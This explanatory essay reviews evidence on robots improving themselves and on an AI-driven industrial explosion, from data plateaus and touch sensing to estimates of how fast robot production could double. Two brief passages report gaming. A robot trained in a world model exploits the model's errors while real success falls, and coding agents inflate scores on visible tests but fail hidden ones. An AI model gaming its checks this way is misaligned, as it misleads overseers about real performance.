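A robot that practises by itself can generate its own training data. In 2025, Mirchandani and colleagues tested how much such data helps, with more than 100 hours of data collection on five simulated tasks and two real ones. Luo and colleagues report that the robots' own data brought modest gains that soon levelled off. Some policies got worse over two to four rounds of collection.

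A likely reason is repetition, as in the recordings from the phone-packing fleet. If the arm can pick up a cup in the middle of the table but not at the edge, a thousand successes in the middle won't teach it to pick one up at the edge. On two of the tasks, Mirchandani and colleagues found that human demonstrations helped more when they started from situations where the robot had failed. The robot's own attempts didn't benefit comparably from starting in those situations, presumably because it seldom found a useful action there.

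A 2026 experiment called PLD shows how much the choice of data can matter. Two specialist policies learned to pick up a cube every time, and each supplied 200 successful recordings to train a general policy. One set of recordings included recoveries from awkward positions that the general policy tended to get into, and the other did not. The general policy trained with the recoveries succeeded in all 30 trials, while the other succeeded in 16.

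Two sets of recordings can therefore be equal in size and success rate but differ greatly in what a robot can learn from them. The fleets of AgiBot robots did better than Mirchandani's policies partly because their training used failures to choose which successes to study. A method called RoboCoach goes further by using a world model to predict where a robot will fail and asking people to demonstrate those steps. One arm trained this way reached a success rate of 75 per cent, compared with 30 per cent when people spread the same number of demonstrations evenly. Levelling off is a weakness of some learning procedures and not a fixed limit on robots, but the best remedies so far often rely on people to supply the missing action.

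### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks robots face a severe shortage of training data. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have no comparable store of experience. Goldberg doubted that simulation or video would soon provide one for tasks done with the hands, and he recommended using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so they could collect data on the job.

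A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. The fleet of 96 robots that packed phones worked for about 660 robot-hours in a day. At that rate, it would need about 3,600 years to collect as many hours, while a million robots working day and night would need about five weeks. The comparison is rough, because an hour of reading and an hour of grasping may yield very different amounts of learning. But it shows that pooling data from fleets answers Goldberg's objection only if companies first build enormous numbers of robots.

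Simulation can reduce the need for real data. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, trained policies for a four-legged robot and a robot hand in simulation, and the policies worked on the real machines without further training. EmbodiRSI, one of the 2026 results that Luo and colleagues collected, builds simulated scenes from the places where a robot works and practises its weak points in those scenes. It reached 83.1 per cent success on 14 steps of real tasks with ten real recordings per step, while a policy with 200 reached 75.0 per cent.

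Learned world models let a robot practise in situations that nobody has programmed into a simulator. In World-VLA-Loop, a robot's real attempts improve a model that generates video of what would happen next, and the robot's control policy then trains inside that model. After two rounds, success rates on two real tasks rose from 13.3 to 50.0 per cent and from 26.7 to 53.3 per cent.

Practising in a world model can also teach a robot to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay in a loose grip, the arm can earn a high score by gripping loosely. This happened in a system called PlayWorld, where performance on one task improved by 65 percentage points, but with longer training the score in the world model kept rising while success on the real robot fell. A robot that trains in a world model needs fewer physical trials, but it still needs some to check the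 model's predictions.

Video of people is plentiful, but it does not include the motor commands a robot would need. A 2026 method partly gets around this by learning from human video how objects move and using this knowledge to suggest corrections when a robot fails. It raised average success on seven real tasks from 40 to 81 per cent.

These results weaken Goldberg's objection for particular tasks, because a robot that starts with a pretrained policy can learn one job with far less data than a language model needs. But Goldberg's estimate is about a robot that could do almost any physical job. The experiments of 2026 provide much less evidence about that general ability, because each study covers only a few tasks, and they do not show how much data it would take.

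### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, argued that robots are collecting the wrong kind of data. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) criticised companies that hoped to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and video doesn't capture their signals. Engineers had decades of experience in recording sound and images before neural networks could use those recordings, but they have no comparable experience with touch. Brooks concluded that more video would not make up for the missing touch data.

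Some of the evidence from 2026 supports him. The AI judges that did worst on contact-heavy assembly tasks were looking at images, which often cannot show whether a part is firmly seated. In the PokeWorld project, a world model that learned to predict touch also learned to represent an object's stiffness, while one that only received touch as an input did not. In another project, DexTouch-WM, researchers replaced half of 200 real recordings with generated ones. Average scores on real tasks fell for all three kinds of policy they trained, even though the model that generated the recordings had become better at prediction.

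Other results show that robots can do delicate work within narrow limits. *ENPIRE* reports 99 per cent success at cutting zip ties, and another method reached 99 per cent at plugging in a USB connector after half an hour of practice. Installing a screw was harder, and practice raised success from 20 to 65 per cent, which would still be far too low for a factory.

Brooks doubted that robots would learn general dexterity from vision, and a robot that masters one connector in a prepared workspace does not prove him wrong. But he did not claim that robots could never learn to use touch. Several teams now train policies with measured forces or predicted fingertip forces, which suggests that his objection is more about today's data and sensors than about a permanent barrier.

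### AI researchers without bodies

The strongest reply to both objections may be that an AI system does not need a body to improve robots. It can write simulators, design sensors and invent training methods that need less data. The earlier method for learning to plug in the USB connector took about five hours to reach its best result, so the newer one cut the robot time by about nine-tenths. If AI speeds up this kind of research, robots could improve quickly even if none of them improves itself.

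There is some evidence that AI can improve how robots learn. Luo and colleagues describe a coding agent that adjusted the training of robots in two laboratories. On four real tasks, the resulting policies scored 0.68, compared with 0.51 for policies from matched set-ups chosen by people. But coding agents can also overestimate their improvements. In a simulated benchmark called RLE-Bench, they raised their scores on the tests they could see but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when hidden tests changed the conditions.

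EndoRSI, a project with a medical robot, shows one way an AI researcher without a body still depends on physical trials. A coding agent under human supervision developed policies for inserting an endoscope into an artificial model of the body. One insertion strategy looked best in the recorded data, but it did not work in trials on the model. Over four generations of policies, successful insertions rose from 2 in 21 attempts to 17 in 21. A faster AI researcher could have analysed the recordings sooner, but it would still have needed a physical trial to discover that the strategy failed.

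## Robots that build robots

Robots could set off an explosion in physical production without improving how they learn. If machines of ordinary ability could run mines, power stations and factories well enough to build more robots and more of these facilities, their numbers would grow exponentially. How explosive the growth would be depends on the doubling time, and estimates of that range from days to several years.

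### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI invents better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories and do all the work those factories need, including mining.

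| Loop | What has to happen before the next round | Delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | about 3 months | about 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making a stock of new chips | many months | about 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new chip factories | years | about 80% | a hundred-thousandfold |

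The last column refers to effective computing power, which counts both the chips and how efficiently the software uses them. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough, and the odds don't account for regulation or war.

Loops that depend more on manufacturing have longer delays. Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in order, starting with the one that has the shortest delay. AI companies have records of their own software work to train on, while much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice.

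Robot production is the feedback loop most likely to accelerate, although it starts last and runs most slowly. Progress speeds up if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, which is the condition λ > β in Jones's equation. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds of acceleration are about even. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that gain. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also argue that the case for RSI is stronger for physical industry than for software.

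### AI-directed workers, robot factories and nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, an AI system watches what they do and advises them, and it reorganises whole factories around what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

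- about 2 times from making ordinary workers as productive as the best
- about 3 times from running every firm as well as the top firms
- about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs

The product is 12, rounded to 10. Studies of mostly manual jobs support the first factor: the best workers, about one in 700, produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The estimate therefore assumes that AI advice could make almost everyone that good. Studies of firms support the second factor. The third is a guess, and it would require the number of manual workers to double. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they don't overlap, but a well-run firm presumably does well partly because it gets more out of its workers.

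The tenfold gain can happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. Further growth needs the second stage, in which robots replace human labour and factories run without people. A whole set of factories would reproduce itself, though no single robot would, and some factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar expect smaller machines to reproduce faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms, partly because a small object has more surface area for its weight and can take in materials faster. This stage is the most speculative, since it requires tiny machines that can build almost anything.

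### From the first doubling to the fastest

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots and AI did all the work.

One estimate starts from existing factories. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that value went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

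The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a highly productive person might do the work of six labourers, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also find a payback time of under six months, point out that outside investors could fund faster growth than the robots' own earnings would allow.

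The two methods agree on about a year, but only after adjustments that Davidson and Hadshar chose by judgement. Their main text puts the first doubling time at around a year, while an appendix ends with "a few years". They describe the work as a rough research note.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings of the robot population to be faster because products get cheaper as companies make more of them. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Computer chips need only 0.2 doublings, and chemicals need between 1 and 10. There are no trustworthy data for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar guess that halving their cost will take between one and five doublings. When a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

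To see how strong this assumption is, suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and so on. The total time in years is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which never exceeds six, however many doublings there are. This is singular growth, and by Ord's theorem it could happen only if the time to build a factory shrank towards zero, so the curve must include a minimum doubling time.

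Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the shortest plausible doubling time for robots. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they think robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but an industry that starts with ore has more to do than a fruit fly, which starts with food that other organisms have made. As a check, they extended the cost curves until robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and got doubling times from a few days to less than a second. A doubling time of less than a second suggests that the curves are unreliable so far beyond the data.

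### An estimate from what industries buy from each other

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the doubling time from government records of what every American industry buys from every other. These input-output tables cover about 400 industries and show, for instance, how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium it takes to make an aircraft. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

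A toy economy shows how the method works. Suppose it has only machine tools and generators. Each tool can make one tool or one generator a year, and needs half a generator's output to run. An economy with 100 tools and 50 generators makes 100 items a year. Two-thirds of them must be tools and one-third generators to keep the proportions right. If each item goes to work as soon as it is finished, both stocks double in about a year.

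With 400 industries, the calculation uses this equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists how much each industry produces. Ax is what industries use up as materials, Dx replaces what wears out, and Kx is all the equipment and buildings they need. The remaining output adds to the equipment and buildings at the growth rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest g that an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

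The result counts physical output, not its price. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a technical version of the estimate, adds the cost of robots and computing, assumes that mining becomes twice as demanding, and allows an average of six months for new buildings to come into use. It gives these doubling times:

| | Plants run as hard as in a national emergency | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
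| Everything goes into growth | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. In the technical version, however, such an increase would raise the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two if plants run as they do now.

These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. If the toy economy had 100 tools but only 20 generators, 60 of the tools would stand idle until it built more generators. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this transition for the United States. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, but energy output would take at least two years after full automation to double, and probably about four. The next doubling would take about half as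 long. Scrapping houses, shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

The method's great strength is that it covers the whole supply chain. Its main assumption is that machines can do every job in that chain. Binder argues that an AI system able to do any remote job would have the spatial reasoning and quick control needed to run a robot. He adds that hardware is already good enough, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. The robots tested in 2026 each mastered only a few tasks, far fewer than running a steelworks would require.

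In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, partial automation has a much smaller effect because the tasks that machines can't do become "weak links" that limit total output, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do those tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is more than four doublings, enough to transform an economy, but this estimate assumes that the freed workers could learn the remaining tasks and would be willing to do them.

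Part 1 concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. The input-output tables cannot settle that question, but they make it hard to accept full automation and still expect growth of only a few per cent a year.

### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from what factories make now. Their study for Epoch AI, the organisation behind the capabilities index, gives these estimates:

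| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Robot arms, an old and settled market, raise it considerably, and without them it would be just under two years. The figure for humanoids is the least reliable. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

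Even with unlimited money, robot production could not jump immediately. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. When wars or other shocks suddenly raised demand for complex goods, output typically grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 per year. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War.

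Most parts are plentiful. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. That is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output, if nobody else buys any reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

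This ceiling can rise, because reducers need accuracy only to within micrometres, which is far less demanding than chipmaking, and Chinese suppliers are expanding. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

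They assume ordinary people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots, whereas Binder assumes robots do everything. The two estimates therefore describe different periods, but they are roughly consistent. In Part 2's model, there are about 20 million robots four years after full automation.

### Robots on the assembly line in late 2026

Humanoid production has grown quickly since the Epoch study. *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that PrimeBOT raised its daily assembly capacity from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days. At 240 a day, it would make about 88,000 a year, more than five times the estimate for the whole world in 2025. Xinhua also reports that PrimeBOT made its second 5,000 robots in two weeks. That is about 360 a day, so either capacity kept rising or one of the figures is imprecise.

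PrimeBOT's capacity doubled about every eight days, as fast as the most extreme forecasts for self-copying robots, but only on the final assembly line. An assembly line can expand quickly while suppliers have spare parts, but its growth has to slow when the parts run out.

A factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, comes closer to robots building robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the robot maker UBTECH started production there on 12 September, with capacity to build 10,000 humanoids a year. According to Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините*, UBTECH's own humanoids unpack, stack, load and carry parts there, alongside human workers. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do, and that the capacity is a planned figure the factory has not yet demonstrated.

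Specialised machines appear to do far more of the work of building robots than humanoids do. People's Daily's *Automated humanoids production line in place* describes a line in Foshan that makes a humanoid every 30 minutes, with 92 per cent of its key processes automated. That percentage covers only one plant. If final assembly were a tenth of the work that goes into a robot, fully automating assembly would still leave nine-tenths to the people who make the motors, chips, gears and steel, unless machines took over that work too.

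These factories are good evidence that companies can scale up humanoid assembly and that robots can help with simple jobs in it. They are very weak evidence that robots can reproduce themselves, because people still run the supply chain.

### Energy, materials, chips and permits

Energy is unlikely to run out early. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that people use only about 0.01 per cent of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. The time it takes to build power stations could still limit growth, and this is the slowest part of Part 2's model. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder expects solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants to replace fossil fuels, with doubling times closer to two years than one at today's costs.

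Materials matter less than one might expect, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. The main concern is copper. The average ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. Part 1 estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have to mine ore containing about 0.15 per cent copper, which would take more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne of metal. Manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium for most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

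Chips raise a more serious doubt. A reader of Part 1 argued that the most advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could hold up growth, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delays, but also that the model might miss such a bottleneck by hiding it inside a larger sector. Precision reducers raise the same problem, because an industry average can hide the lack of one essential part.

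Binder thinks some country will always permit robot factories, because it can grow rich by allowing what others forbid. This is a reasonable argument that regulation would not stop an industrial explosion everywhere, but a weaker argument that regulation would not slow it. A permissive country without chip factories, copper mines or gear makers would have to import from countries with stricter rules or build the whole supply chain itself.

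### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Starting from about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, they would bring production to about 16 million a year.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoid output from 2022 to 2025 | 5 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar; Binder | 10 years |
| 3 years | Average across robot types | 30 years |

Production would reach the present reducer ceiling after about five of the ten doublings. A higher starting point helps less than a shorter doubling time. If PrimeBOT kept up 240 robots a day, its output alone would save about two and a half doublings, but the rest would still take more than 22 years at three years each. The pace would probably not stay constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to speed up as robots get cheaper, while Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoids can keep up their present rate.

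*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* asks what it would take to double in four to eight months without new technology. An economy would have to do most of the following:

- leave out everything that factories provide only for people, such as offices and canteens
- run ordinary plants nearly as well as the best ones
- build cheap machines that wear out sooner, since an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine
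- go back to older methods that use more labour and less machinery, because robot labour would be cheap
- build at the fastest speeds yet demonstrated, with no time lost to permits

The last condition becomes more important as growth speeds up, because equipment contributes nothing while it is under construction. Suppose that a factory produces r times its own value in new factories each year, and that each new factory takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies g = r·e^(−gτ). With a delay of six months, the doubling times are:

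| Yearly output as a multiple of the factory's value | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |

Making factories four times as productive cuts the doubling time to a quarter if new factories can be built without delay, but only to about two-fifths if construction takes time. Doubling in weeks would therefore require factories that could be built in weeks, however productive they were.

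### Designing a better robot and having a million of them

A superintelligence could design a better robot long before it had many robots of that design. Thousands of copies of it could work on the design at once and test it in simulators, but the result would be a computer file, and someone would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

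A good design could relax some of these limits. If a new type of joint halved the number of reducers in each robot, the same supply would be enough for a million humanoids a year instead of 500,000. But the new joint might need new machine tools, and engineers would have to run prototypes until they wore out to learn how long the joint lasts.

Better control software would spread much faster, because a company could copy it to every suitable robot within hours. The benefit would depend on how many capable robots already existed. In 2025, factories made about 2,000 robot vacuum cleaners and other wheeled machines for every humanoid, and few of those machines could help to build anything. There are already billions of people who can work with their hands, so Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to come before robot factories. For the same reason, even a superintelligence would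 probably depend on human workers for its first few years of construction.
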